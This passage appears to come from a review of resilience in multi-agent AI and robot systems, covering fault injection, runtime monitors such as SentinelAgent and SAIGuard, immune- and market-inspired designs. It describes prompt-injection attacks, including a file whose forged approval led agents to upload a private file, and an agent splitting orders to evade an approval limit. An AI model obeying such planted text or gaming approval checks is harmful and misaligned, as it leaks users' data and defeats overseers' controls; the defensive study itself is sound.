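All the methods showed robots breaking the fire-exit rule, but they disagreed about how much. With data from the simple simulator, the probabilistic model had a robot in the red zone in 14 of 200 time steps. With data from the detailed simulator, the figure was 46. The real robots did worse still:

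| Average time out of 200 seconds | Detailed simulator | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| A robot in the red zone | 46 seconds | 73 seconds |
| More than one robot in the amber zone | 11 seconds | 44 seconds |
| A single robot in the amber zone | 31 seconds | 80 seconds |

Chance may explain part of the difference, because the robots moved at random and there were few trials. The cameras also lost track of robots under carriers, so 10% to 21% of the position data was missing. The probabilistic models add little independent support, because any error in the simulators' data would also affect them. The real robots provide the best confirmation that the problem exists.

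The researchers suggest marking the exit with a Bluetooth beacon and programming the robots to avoid it. In the simple simulator, robots also spent more time avoiding obstacles than working, which could leave the whole swarm busy without getting anything done. Both problems appeared before anyone had installed the swarm in a real cloakroom.

### Fault injection before release

Requirements for performance under faults are useful only if someone tests them by causing faults. Zhou and colleagues point out that many communication faults are too rare or too dangerous to wait for in a live system. Fault injection is older than language-model agents. In *Combining fault injection and model checking to verify fault tolerance*, Ezekiel and Lomuscio automatically added faults to models of multi-agent systems and checked the results.

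Netflix popularized chaos engineering, the practice of deliberately causing failures in one's own running systems. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) applies this practice to language-model agents that use tools, and also measures whether they perform consistently.

The software in AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* intercepts the responses that agents receive from a language model and simulates faults. There are six basic faults, such as an error, a delay or a response cut to 30% of its length. Each can affect text or tool calls and occur once, always, at random or in a burst. This gives 48 settings (6 × 2 × 4), and another 17 combine faults or vary their position, for a total of 65. Developers can use them without changing the agents' code.

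According to the project's page, the ranking of systems by robustness was the same across four models, but its figures show only that a pipeline always lost the most. Cut-off responses did the most damage, yet attempts to diagnose them succeeded only 4.3% of the time.

AgentChaos mostly damages responses mechanically, while *MAS-FIRE* (Jia, Deng and colleagues, 2026) adds semantic faults. It defines 15 types, which are injected by changing agents' instructions, rewriting their output or redirecting their messages. One fault tells an agent to accept everything a colleague sends as absolute truth. Another gives the team contradictory requirements, such as a 10% discount on orders over $100 and a rule that the discount must never exceed $5. A second language model writes the subtler faults, for instance by turning a "likely" claim into a definite one. Teams that worked in repeated cycles withstood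 over 40% of the faults that made linear teams collapse.

Semantic faults, such as a tool returning bad data, deserve particular attention because agents often handle obvious failures well. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five single-agent set-ups passed an average of 92% of tests in which a tool failed, but only 48% of those in which it returned bad data.

Finding the cause of a failure afterwards is also difficult. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested language models on 275 records from five agent systems, with some records containing one of ten types of fault. The models were poor at naming and locating the fault, although comparing the record with a matching clean run helped with some types. Developers therefore have a reason to keep records of clean runs.

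In *Regularly test degraded system performance*, Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, advises developers to inject faults at least monthly and to write down in advance which backup should take over, how much performance may fall and how long recovery may take. AWS also recommends blocking a release if the system handles failures worse than before.

One successful run per fault is weak evidence, because results vary between runs. To be 95% confident that a fault causes failure less than 1% of the time, a developer needs about 299 runs without a failure, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. Testing all 65 AgentChaos settings this way would take more than 19,000 runs, so most developers would have to concentrate on the faults that could do the most harm.

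### Coverage when a fault is a sentence

In ordinary software testing, coverage is the share of countable items, such as lines of code, that the tests have exercised. A developer can measure coverage of the 65 AgentChaos settings in the same way. Applying each of the 15 MAS-FIRE fault types to each of the shop's five agents would give at most 75 combinations, but testing all of them would not cover every fault, because a single type such as "invented fact" includes endless possible inventions. For example, the team may reject an invented claim that the payment provider has closed down but accept one that it changed its refund rules last week.

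A test suite can cover most fault types and still miss many of the faults that matter. A tester can improve coverage by trying many wordings of each type and reporting the failure rate, but that rate reflects only the wordings that the fault-writing model tends to produce. If that model is similar to the one the agents use, it may leave out the same errors the agents would overlook. According to *FLARE*, how to define the full range of a multi-agent system's behaviour is an open problem.

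A safety case offers another way to measure test coverage, as the share of steps in its argument that somebody has tried to break. Each step of the shop's argument can have its own tests, including attempts to edit the payment tests or to release a change without running them. This doesn't make the list of faults complete, but it directs testing to the faults that would undermine the claim.

### Monitoring the group as a graph

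Because testing cannot cover every possible fault, developers can also monitor agents at runtime. One method represents the group as a graph whose nodes are agents and tools and whose links are messages and tool calls.

*SentinelAgent* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses an additional agent to watch this graph. This agent checks whether each agent keeps to its role and whether a message contains a hostile instruction. It also compares sequences of steps with known attack routes, since steps that each look harmless can do harm in combination.

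The researchers tested the monitor on a team of agents that sorts, summarises and answers email. An attacker sent a message that looked like a routine staff notice, contained a malicious link and asked to be forwarded. The answering agent forwarded it. The attack followed the same path through the graph as an ordinary reply, so the monitor had to examine the message's content as well as its path.

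In a second test, on Microsoft's Magentic-One system, a user asked the agents to open a text file. The file contained a message stating that they could see its contents only by running it as a program, along with a forged conversation in which the user approved this. The agents ran the program, which uploaded a private file to an outside server.

SentinelAgent detected the attacks in both systems, but He and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates. They note that treating every unexpected path as an attack would cause many false alarms, so people review the list of suspicious paths and the doubtful cases. A simpler safeguard, ordinary code that let the answering agent write only to the original sender, might have stopped the forwarded email without the monitor having to recognise the attack.

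SentinelAgent analyses records of steps that agents have taken, which may be too late if a step has already leaked private data. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, instead check each message before delivery, in four steps:

1. The system represents each agent's role, memory and history as a list of numbers, and adds the new message to the recipient's list.
2. A neural network estimates how the message would affect the other agents, with each layer standing for one round of communication.
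3. A second network, trained only on normal runs, tries to reconstruct the result. It should do this poorly when the result is unlike anything in those runs.
4. If the reconstruction error is above a threshold, the system blocks the message or asks the sender to write it again.

This is a rough simulation, because it estimates the message's influence without running the agents' language models. The threshold is

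τ = m + k × 1.4826 × MAD

Here m is the median error in normal runs, and MAD is the median distance of those errors from m. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation, and k sets the system's tolerance. Suppose five normal runs have errors of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.9. The median is 1.2 and the MAD is 0.1, so with k = 3 the threshold is about 1.64. The run with an error of 1.9 barely affects the threshold, but a similar message in future would trigger a false alarm.

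Shi and colleagues tested SAIGuard mainly on teams of eight agents running GPT-4o mini, with three attacks in each. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Attack | No defence | Best rival overall | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile instructions in a prompt | 19.3% | 9.1% | 8.5% |
| Hostile instructions through a tool | 54.1% | 17.5% | 9.6% |
| False information in memory | 51.2% | 39.0% | 3.4% |
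| Altered messages between agents | 14.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Average | 34.6% | 16.5% | 5.4% |

With the defence, the teams' accuracy rose from 64% to 90%. Asking an honest sender to rewrite an altered message probably helped because it keeps the sender's work, which the rival defence loses when it removes suspected agents.

On the dataset of false memories, SAIGuard caught 99.0% of harmful messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were harmful. The 98.4% figure would be much lower where attacks are rare. If three-eighths of the test messages were harmful, in line with three attackers among eight agents, SAIGuard would have flagged about 1% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, if only one message in a thousand were harmful, there would be about ten false alarms for every harmful message. Raising k would reduce false alarms but miss more attacks. In tests, values between 2 and 4 worked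 best.

These tests also used deliberate attacks. An honest mistake, such as a wrong refund amount in an otherwise ordinary message, may not differ enough from normal communication to cross the threshold. A new model or a new division of labour could make harmless messages look abnormal until the developer retrains the system.

Neither paper gives a figure for the delay or computation that monitoring adds, though He and colleagues acknowledge that analysing the graph may take a lot of computation in large systems. Every message in SAIGuard has to wait for a check.

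A central monitor also brings back a single point of failure. If it crashes, the developer has to choose between stopping all messages and letting them through unchecked. If an attacker can mislead it, all agents lose its protection at once. He et al. assume nobody has compromised their monitor, but concede that it runs on a language model and may be vulnerable to hostile text. Hard limits in ordinary code, such as spending caps and restricted permissions, would still hold if the monitor failed.

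### Six failure modes inside one organisation

Monitoring and fault injection both require some idea of what to look for. Reid and colleagues, at Australia's Gradient Institute, use invented examples to describe six ways a group of agents can fail even when one organisation controls them all.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failure | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and other agents buy materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks to match. |
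| Communication failure | A power-grid agent reports that a substation is "stable". The agent that informs the public takes this to mean "fixed", and the surge in demand causes another blackout. |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new scheme. |
| Conformity bias | A planning group adopts one agent's preference for social media and ignores better ways to reach customers. |
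| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders stock for an expected rush while another raises prices by 250%, which ends the rush. |
| Mixed motives | One agent demands approval for orders above $10,000, so another splits its orders into lots of $9,999. |

In the last two examples, no agent is broken and no message is wrong. A tool that injects faults into individual agents could miss these failures, because they come from how the agents' goals and actions combine. Reid and colleagues recommend simulations in which the real agents interact for long enough to adapt to each other.

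One recommended approach is for organisations to test in four stages, each with more exposure to real consequences. Simple simulations come first, then tests in an isolated but realistic environment, then a small pilot with extra human oversight, and finally full use with monitoring. If the results of one stage contradict those of the previous stage, the organisation should find out why before continuing. A successful pilot can still mislead, because the extra people overseeing it may be solving coordination problems that will return when those people leave.

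Reid and colleagues also suggest multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor. If agents fail 1% of the time in simulation and the factor is five, the organisation should plan for 5%. The cloakroom experiment shows how hard it is to choose this factor. The real robots spent 1.6 times as long in the red zone as the detailed simulator predicted, but groups of two or more spent four times as long in the amber zone as it predicted. A factor based on the first measurement would have been far too small for the second.

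### Standards and changing systems

Existing standards offer limited help with groups. Abeywickrama and colleagues found in 2023 that ISO's safety standards for industrial and service robots covered individual robots but not behaviour that arises in a swarm. Reid and colleagues wrote in July 2025 that the governance of language-model groups had emerging principles but no established standards or mature practices. AWS's recommendations are more specific, but they are a vendor's advice, not a standard that an independent body could certify against.

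Any standard would also have to account for frequent changes to these systems. Reid and colleagues warn that rewording an agent's prompt or giving it a new tool effectively creates a different agent. The shop's safety case should therefore record which models, prompts and permissions its evidence covers. If the owner replaces the reviewer's model, the proof about the release protocol may still hold, but the old reviewer's results on planted bugs no longer apply. The owner has to repeat those tests before relying on the new reviewer.

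## Designs borrowed from living systems

A monitor trained only on normal runs can flag a new kind of attack, and the immune system can similarly detect unfamiliar threats. The body makes the receptors of its T cells, a type of white blood cell, partly at random. T cells that react to the body's own proteins then die in the thymus, so whatever a surviving T cell reacts to is probably foreign. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, adapted this process, called negative selection, to detect altered files. Somayaji, in *Learning from the Immune System*, describes their work as the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer. Other designers have since borrowed from the nervous system, gene regulation and insect colonies.

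### Detectors that match nothing normal

Negative selection works in four steps:

1. The program cuts the data it protects, called "self", into segments of equal length.
2. It generates random strings of the same length.
3. It discards any random string that matches a segment. Two strings match if they agree in at least r neighbouring positions.
4. It keeps the remaining strings as detectors and regularly compares them with the data. If a detector ever matches, something has changed.

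In an example from the paper, the self segments are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and r is 2.

| Random string | Segment it matches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0000, in the last three positions | Discarded |
| 1100 | 0000, in the last two positions | Discarded |
| 1101 | None | Kept as a detector |

Suppose a virus changes the segment 0011 to 0101. The detector 1101 matches the new segment in the last three positions, so the program reports a change. But if the virus changes the segment to 1000, the program does not detect it. More detectors would not help, because each of the other 15 four-bit strings matches a self segment. The detector 1101 catches eight of the 12 possible foreign segments.

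The main experiments used segments of 32 bits and required eight neighbouring bits to agree for a match. Two random strings then match with a probability P of about 5%, and a set of N detectors misses a random change with probability (1 − P)ᴺ. With 46 detectors, that probability is 9.4%, regardless of how much data they protect.

Making the detectors takes the most computation, because a random string can be used only if it matches none of the segments. To get 46 detectors, the researchers needed about 69 random strings for eight segments, but about 35,000 for 128 segments, which is only 512 bytes of data. By the same formula, 256 segments would take about 24 million. Requiring a longer match means fewer random strings are needed, but each detector then covers fewer possible changes.

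The method's main strength is that each computer can make its own random detectors. In a test on a compiled program, a set of 50 detectors missed a change to a single instruction 62% of the time. Five computers with separate sets would all miss it only about 9% of the time, because their misses are independent, unlike those of copies of one language model.

Forrest and colleagues also tested the method on a real virus, Timid, which adds 300 bytes to a file. Ten detectors caught it in every trial on one file. However, the method cannot detect deletions, and it needs data that rarely changes. An attacker could also try to build a virus entirely from segments already in the file. The researchers suggested using a different segment length on each computer to prevent this. They said practical use against viruses was still an open problem.

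The group then applied the method to intrusion detection, treating a network's normal traffic as "self". *A Distributed Approach to Anomaly Detection* (D'haeseleer, Forrest and Helman, 1997) lists the method's main advantages as being distributable, local and tunable. But the method is harder to use on a network, because new users and programs keep arriving and their legitimate traffic looks foreign at first. The 1994 experiments did not test this, because their files changed only when the researchers changed them. Monitors such as SAIGuard have the same problem when a team's model changes.

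### Vaccines for agents

*Agent-Native Immune System* (Shen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a much broader design for language-model agents, with six layers that each have a biological counterpart.

| Layer | Biological counterpart | What it does in software |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | DNA integrity and repair | Proves an agent's identity with a key held in hardware |
| L1 | Skin and other barriers | Filters inputs and isolates risky operations before the model sees them |
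| L2 | Fast, general immune defences | Applies fixed rules and looks for known attacks |
| L3 | T cells, B cells and antibodies | Creates new defences against unfamiliar attacks |
| L4 | Surveillance between cells | Audits messages and trust between agents |
| L5 | Immune memory and vaccination | Shares successful defences with other agents |

A "vaccine" in this design is a defence against one kind of attack. It can be an ordinary rule, such as a list of permitted tools, or a change inside the model. For example, the system can add a fixed set of numbers, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity to push it away from harmful reasoning, or load a small add-on to the model's weights, called a LoRA adapter.

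When an agent detects something unusual, the system drafts possible vaccines and tests them on a collection of harmless actions. It measures each one's autoimmunity rate:

autoimmunity rate = harmless actions blocked / harmless actions tested

The system rejects a vaccine if the rate is above a limit, typically 1% to 5%, or if the vaccine makes the agent's reasoning noticeably less consistent with its goal. It then installs the accepted vaccines and sends them to other agents, each with an expiry date and a signature that proves where it came from.

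Even with a low limit on the share of harmless actions each vaccine may block, an agent with many vaccines could block too many. If 20 vaccines each independently block 1% of harmless actions, together they block about 18%. Shen and colleagues address part of this problem by requiring that LoRA vaccines also stay within the limit when combined.

Sharing vaccines could protect a whole group after one attack, but it could also spread a mistake. If a vaccine wrongly blocks refunds, all the online shop's agents could stop giving refunds on the same day. The signature would not prevent this. Testing a new vaccine on one agent first would limit the damage but leave the others unprotected for longer.

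The paper also models an outbreak with equations for the numbers of susceptible, infected, recovered and vaccinated agents. In what appears to be an error, agents whose protection wears off leave the vaccinated group but don't return to the susceptible one, so they disappear from the model. Shen and colleagues describe the design as a conceptual blueprint and have not yet run large-scale experiments on its false alarms or response times. They also warn that constant vaccination may push attackers to develop better attacks, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria.

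### Computers that regulate themselves

In 2001, IBM proposed "autonomic" computers that would look after themselves, much as the autonomic nervous system controls functions such as heart rate and temperature without conscious attention. The company feared that software was becoming too complex for even skilled people to install and maintain. Kephart and Chess (2003), in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*, describe systems that configure, optimise, repair and protect themselves, while people only set the goals.

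Each part of such a system, such as a server or a database, has a manager program that repeats four steps:

1. **Monitor:** collect measurements from the part and its surroundings.
2. **Analyse:** work out whether something is wrong or could be better.
3. **Plan:** choose what to change.
4. **Execute:** make the change, then continue monitoring.

All four steps draw on a shared store of knowledge, so engineers call the loop MAPE-K, after the steps' initials and K for knowledge.

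Kephart and Chess give the example of an accounting system that installs an upgrade with five new modules. Within minutes, automatic tests find wrong results in three of them, and the system goes back to the old version. Another program then uses the logs and a record of module dependencies to find which of the three is at fault. It sends a report to a human developer, who fixes the code.

Some of these ideas soon reached products. IBM's database software gained a tool that compared the predicted resource use of each step of a query with its actual use. Huebscher and McCann point out in a survey that work on self-managing software is older than IBM's name for it. Researchers still treat the four-step loop as the standard pattern for self-managing systems. The wider vision included programs that would find their own suppliers, negotiate contracts with them and replace those that failed. Kephart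 and Chess expected this to take many years, and warned that it would be virtually impossible to build a test system as large and complex as the real ones.

### A loop in every agent

Darabi, Naik and colleagues, in *Resilience in Ambient Multi-Agent LLMs via Decentralized Bio-Autonomic Control*, a paper from the AAAI conference in 2026, combine IBM's loop with a model of another immune cell. Dendritic cells collect signs of danger and safety from the body's tissues before they activate T cells. In the software version, each agent watches its exchanges with every other agent and adds up three signals: S for normal behaviour, D for unexpected behaviour and P for known attacks. Once the total is large enough, it calculates a danger score:

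k = (w_D·D + w_P·P − w_S·S) / (w_D·D + w_P·P + w_S·S)

The weights w determine how much each signal counts. The score runs from −1 (safe) to 1 (dangerous). With equal weights and totals of S = 6, D = 3 and P = 1, the score is (3 + 1 − 6)/10, or −0.2.

To choose an action, the agent then subtracts a penalty from the expected value of any risky option. The penalty is larger when the danger score is high and trust in the other agent is low. The agent also updates that trust, which is the share of all evidence so far that is good. It periodically averages its trust ratings with those of a randomly chosen peer, a process known as gossip.

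The researchers tested this with ten language models, using the same four kinds of task and the same methods for injecting faults as Huang and colleagues. When they altered 20% of messages in teams running GPT-4o, scores fell by 4.8%, and the teams later recovered 93.4% of that loss. The best rival system's scores fell by 21.6%, and it recovered 19.3% of that loss. Two of the four rivals were older methods for training cooperating agents by reward, which were not designed to resist this kind of fault.

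A more informative test removed parts of the trust system while keeping the model (GPT-4o) and the fault (one malicious agent per team) the same.

| Version | Identified the malicious agent | Malicious agent steered the decision | Drop in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No record of trust | 18% | 65.4% | 24.3% |
| Each agent's own experience only | 73% | 15.2% | 9.1% |
| Experience and gossip | 94% | 1.5% | 4.8% |

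Most of the improvement came from agents remembering how others had treated them, and gossip improved the results further. The researchers did not test a version without the dendritic-cell score, so the experiment does not show whether this immune-inspired score works better than a simpler measure of danger.

Another set of results, from a cooperative cooking game, looks doubtful. At all six difficulty levels, with both GPT-3.5 and o1-mini, the baseline's score for following the cooking process under a fault is 60% of its fault-free score, to the last decimal place. Separate runs would be very unlikely to produce this pattern, which suggests that someone calculated the scores under a fault from the fault-free ones.

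The trust system is also slow to respond when an agent's behavior changes. If an agent behaves well for 100 assessments and then turns malicious, trust in it falls to one half only after another 100 assessments, assuming the bad ones are as strong as the good ones were. Darabi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest giving old evidence less weight over time. They leave attacks by several cooperating agents to future work. Gossip may be vulnerable to such attacks because it averages every rating, including false ones, instead of discarding extremes, as LeBlanc and colleagues' method does.

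The framework is also partly centralised. The agents share a small model that turns raw messages into the three signals, and a central server combines their updates to it. Encryption keeps the server from reading any one agent's update, but the model stops improving if the server fails, and a bad update from the server could mislead all the agents.

### Genes and a theorem about errors

Cells also control themselves through genes. Proteins switch genes on and off, and some of those genes make proteins that control other genes. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, compares these networks with teams of agents. The comparison concerns interfaces, meaning what a component can put out and what it can take in. For a gene, the outputs are proteins and the inputs are regulatory signals. For an agent's capability, they are actions and observations. Both have the mathematical form

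P(y) = Σ y^(I_o), summed over every output o

where I_o is the set of inputs the component can accept after producing output o.

Banu uses this comparison to turn patterns from cells into designs for software. In one common pattern, a signal activates a gene both directly and through an intermediate, and the gene responds only if both routes are active. In the software version, an action goes ahead only if one agent proposes it and another approves it. Banu notes that the pattern filters out brief signals in the cell but catches errors in the software. As with Ghanem's builder and tester, the second agent helps less if both tend to fail on the same cases.

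Banu also proves a theorem about how errors add up when several agents each do part of a job. Suppose there are n agents, each makes an error with probability p, and any uncorrected error ruins the result. If nobody checks their work and their errors are independent, the job fails with probability

P(fail) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Error amplification, A, is this probability divided by p, and it cannot exceed n. If a central agent catches a share d of the errors, p becomes p(1 − d) in the formula for the probability, and A cannot exceed n(1 − d).

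If three agents each have a 10% error rate, the job fails 27.1% of the time without a check, so A is 2.71. With a reviewer that catches half the errors, it fails 14.3% of the time, and A is 1.43.

The exact figures depend on the agents' errors being independent, but the upper limits do not, because the probability of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities. Shared errors do the most damage in a majority vote, but they reduce failures here because one error is enough to ruin a job. If the three agents always made their errors on the same jobs, only 10% of unchecked jobs would fail.

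Correlation between the workers and the reviewer still matters, so a designer should measure d on the workers' own errors, as in Ghanem's test. The theorem also leaves out errors the central agent introduces.

Banu compares the theorem with Kim and colleagues' measurements, which gave amplification of 17.2 for independent agents and 4.4 for centralised teams. The theorem puts the two in the same order. However, Banu notes that most of those teams had three agents, so the theorem would limit A to three. Both measurements exceed that limit, so they cannot be measuring the same quantity as A. Banu accepts that the measurements do not test the formula directly, and that the comparison puts known design intuitions into formal terms without independently validating them. Kim and colleagues had already published their results, so the theorem did not predict them. Agreement on the order is also weak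 support, because almost any model in which a check catches some errors would give the same order.

### Signals that fade

Another pattern comes from quorum sensing, in which bacteria of some species release a chemical and change their behaviour together once enough of it has built up. In a software version, agents that notice something suspicious add to a shared signal that fades over time, and the system raises an alarm when the signal passes a threshold. Banu's companion paper, *Do Biological Structural Guarantees Earn Their Complexity?* (2026), tested this in simulations with 40% of the agents compromised. The method caught 71% to 87% of real problems with no false alarms, a combination that neither majority voting nor separate detectors achieved.

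Ant trails also fade, but the locks that Carlini's and Cursor's agents used did not expire, and abandoned locks delayed Cursor's team. If each lock expired after an hour unless its owner renewed it, a crashed agent would block a task for at most an hour. The time limit would need care, because a slow agent could lose its lock while still working, and a second agent might then start the same task.

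Banu proposes a richer version based on developing embryos, in which cells decide what to become partly from the local concentration of certain chemicals. Each agent has a number that stands for a concentration. At every step, some agents add to their number, part of it spreads to their neighbours, and all the numbers shrink slightly. Agents near a difficult task could then behave differently from those far away without a leader telling them to. The current version runs only in a single process on one computer, and Banu is still testing it at a realistic scale.

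### What an analogy can show

Living systems survive many kinds of failure, but often by letting individuals die. An ant colony can lose foragers every day, and natural selection can improve a species even though most of its members leave no descendants. *Principles of a Computer Immune System* (Somayaji, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 1997) includes disposable parts and imperfect detection among the features worth copying. These features suit agents that an operator can restart, but not the people who depend on those agents. Forrest and colleagues accept a somewhat higher risk of intrusion at any one site in return for high reliability across the whole system. If the shop had five payment servers and only four caught an attack, the system would have detected the attack, but customers of the fifth server could still be charged twice.

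Immune systems can also attack the body's own tissues, as in autoimmune diseases. Software that isolates suspicious agents could similarly isolate honest ones, especially if they behave unusually during an emergency. One safeguard borrowed from immune systems is to require two signals. Banu's software treats an agent as compromised only if its behaviour is unusual and there is separate evidence, such as a failed test or a repeated anomaly. This should reduce false alarms, but it gives an attacker more time if the second signal is slow to arrive.

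Many of the successful tests use artificial data. Banu's immune monitor detected all the compromised agents in one set of simulations and wrongly flagged 0.4% of the healthy ones. But the simulation created the compromised agents by changing the same kinds of measurements the monitor watches, such as response times and vocabulary. An attacker who kept those measurements normal would be much harder to detect. Banu states that these tests show whether the software behaves as designed, not how often it would fail in real use.

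The apparent benefit of a biological design also depends on what it is compared with. In another of Banu's simulations, a method inspired by the way cells ration energy completed every critical operation during bursts of demand because it reserved resources for them. A simple budget counter without such a reserve completed 39.8%. Ordinary software can do the same with a priority rule, so the result is better evidence for setting priorities than for copying cells. Negative selection faces a stronger alternative in its original use, because a standard checksum detects nearly any change to a file, including deletions, with very little computation.

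Banu replies to critics of biological analogies that the designs borrow structure, not mechanism. The shared interface lets a pattern carry over from cells to software, but Banu does not claim that the two work the same way or fail at the same rates. Some of Banu's own results support this caution. Biological ideas helped organise the code, but neither evolutionary search nor language models beat random changes in the search for better agent configurations.

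This reply answers the complaint that agents are nothing like cells, but it also gives up the most persuasive reason for copying cells: their methods have worked for a very long time. That record depends on mechanisms and failure rates that the software does not share. The interface is so general that it also describes a vending machine, which has outputs and accepts certain inputs after each one, so it cannot show which of a cell's many patterns would help a team of agents. Each borrowed design therefore needs its own tests against the best ordinary alternative.

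## Designs borrowed from markets, organisations and institutions

The cells of one body share nearly all their genes and mostly work towards the same end, but farmers who draw water from the same canal often have conflicting goals, and so do traders. Human institutions have long had to deal with such conflicts and with scarce resources, the same conditions in which self-organising agents flooded a queue and sabotaged each other's work.

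### One round of bidding

In *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980), the computer scientist Reid Smith borrowed the way companies put work out to tender. An agent with a task to hand out becomes its manager, and the agent that takes it on becomes the contractor. Any agent can play either part, and a contractor can split its task and become a manager itself. In the online shop, a round could go like this:

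1. The agent that found the double charge announces the job. It describes the task, the access an agent needs and what a bid should contain, and sets a deadline for bids.
2. Each free agent compares this announcement with any others it has received and bids on the task that suits it best. One offers to finish the fix in 20 minutes, another in 35.
3. The manager awards the job to the faster bidder.
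4. The contractor sends progress reports and then the result.

Suppose the contractor crashes after 12 minutes. A manager that only waits for the result notices at minute 20, announces the job again and gets a fix from the second bidder at minute 55. If it expects a progress report every five minutes, it notices at minute 15 and has the fix at minute 50. The system doesn't need a spare agent, and a crashed contractor can't block the task indefinitely the way an abandoned lock can.

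The manager is still a single point of failure for its own task, though not for other managers' tasks. The protocol also relies on accurate bids. An agent that always promises to finish in ten minutes and never delivers could win every round unless managers track its record. Smith demonstrated the protocol through a worked example on a sensor network, without injecting faults.

### Markets for agents with different owners

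In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider much larger markets, in which agents trade on behalf of different people. They distinguish these markets by whether somebody designed them and how easily trouble inside them can spread to the human economy. Without intervention, they expect a market to emerge by accident, with few barriers between it and the human economy. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, a sudden market collapse that automated trading programs are thought to have set off. A separate currency for agents could provide a partial barrier.

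One proposal for sharing scarce resources is an auction based on the work of the philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent starts with the same number of credits. The result is fair if it passes an "envy test", meaning that no user would prefer another's purchases and leftover credits to their own. Suppose two agents, each with 100 credits, bid for computing time. One pays 70 to run immediately, and the other pays 10 to run overnight. The result passes if the first user prefers running immediately with 30 credits left, and the second prefers waiting with 90 left.

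Equal budgets do not make agents equally good at bargaining, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic's Project Deal, a week-long market in December 2025, tested bargaining rather than resilience, but it shows how much bargaining skill can matter. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that Claude agents traded items for 69 employees without human help. In some runs, each person had an even chance of getting a stronger or a weaker model. The stronger agents sold for more and bought for less. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker agent did not notice, and rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger agent did.

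The second DeepMind proposal, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, concerns artificial general intelligence, an AI system that can do any task people routinely do. It might first appear as a "patchwork" of agents with complementary skills, none of them general alone. The researchers therefore propose four layers of defence: market rules, minimum standards for each agent, monitoring, and outside regulation. These are some of the market rules:

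| Rule | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Deposit | An agent pledges assets before a high-risk job and loses them if an independent overseer finds misconduct |
| Pollution charge | An agent pays more to add data to a shared store that already holds nearly the same data |
| Transaction charge | Every interaction costs a tiny amount |
| Circuit breaker | Unusual activity raises charges, slows particular agents or pauses the market |

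A transaction charge could have discouraged the agents that sent 2.4 million requests to get 117 jobs accepted. At a hundredth of a cent per request, they would have paid about $2 for each accepted job, while an agent that sent ten requests would have paid a tenth of a cent.

Deposits are harder to set. If an agent can gain g by cheating and the overseer catches a share d of cheats, the deposit must exceed g/d to make cheating unprofitable on average. For a gain of $50 and a 20% chance of detection, it must exceed $250. But if the overseer also wrongly condemns 2% of honest jobs, a $250 deposit means that honest agents lose an average of $5 per job. None of these charges deters an agent that does not respond to costs.

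The closest test of deposits is Strobel and colleagues' robot swarm, in which robots that sent false reports gradually ran out of tokens. The swarm judged reports against its own collective estimate, whereas the DeepMind design has a separate overseer. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures have yet to be fully developed in practice. They also say the protection depends on the layers failing in largely uncorrelated ways. If the overseers run on the same model as the traders, one misleading document could deceive both.

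### Organisations inside organisations

The British management theorist Stafford Beer took the nervous system as his guide to how firms survive change. In his viable system model, which he set out in *Brain of the Firm* (1972), units run themselves under a few central functions. A larger version of the shop might divide them like this:

| System | Function | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the work | Separate teams for payments, stock and deliveries |
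| 2 | Keeps units from disrupting each other | A shared timetable for releases |
| 3 | Divides resources and audits the units | An agent that sets budgets and makes spot checks |
| 4 | Watches the outside world and plans ahead | An agent that follows changes in payment rules |
| 5 | Sets the purpose and settles conflicts between systems 3 and 4 | The owner |

The payments team has the same five functions inside it, and so does any team within that. Beer based this nesting on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby's principle that a controller needs at least as many different responses as there are kinds of disturbance that call for different ones. A central manager with 20 responses cannot deal separately with 1,000 kinds of problem, so the units have to handle most of them. An urgent alarm can skip levels if the unit concerned does not fix the problem in time.

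Beer's best-known trial was Project Cybersyn, which he began for Chile's government in 1971. Its telex network helped officials keep supplies moving during a strike by truck owners in 1972, but a coup ended the project in 1973, before it was complete. Cybersyn is a single case with nothing to compare it with, and no one seems to have published a controlled test of the full model with language-model agents. Cursor's nested planners resemble part of Beer's model, and the company's failed integrator, which hundreds of workers had to wait for, illustrates why Beer limited central functions. But Cursor arrived at its design by trial and error, so its results do not test Beer's model.

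Other designers borrow from management textbooks. *Toward an Organizational Science of Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) builds teams from nine standard team roles, five ways of coordinating, and a chart showing who is responsible, accountable, consulted or informed. The software checks that at most one role is accountable, which prevents two agents from both having final authority but allows a team in which nobody is accountable.

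Dochkina considers fixed roles a mistake for agents. People keep to one job partly because retraining is expensive, whereas a language model can switch from architect to analyst without retraining. But roles can limit damage. In the DeepMind design, an agent's registered role determines which tools and data it can use. A shop could let any agent write a fix but allow only one to issue refunds.

### A constitution in three rings

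Dochkina proposes a constitution that gives agents more freedom over how they work than over why.

| Ring | What it covers | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mission, values and an agent's right to sit out a task | People only |
| 2 | Measures of success, governance and audits | The agents propose, people approve |
| 3 | Coordination settings, batch sizes and thresholds | The agents, by testing alternatives against each other |

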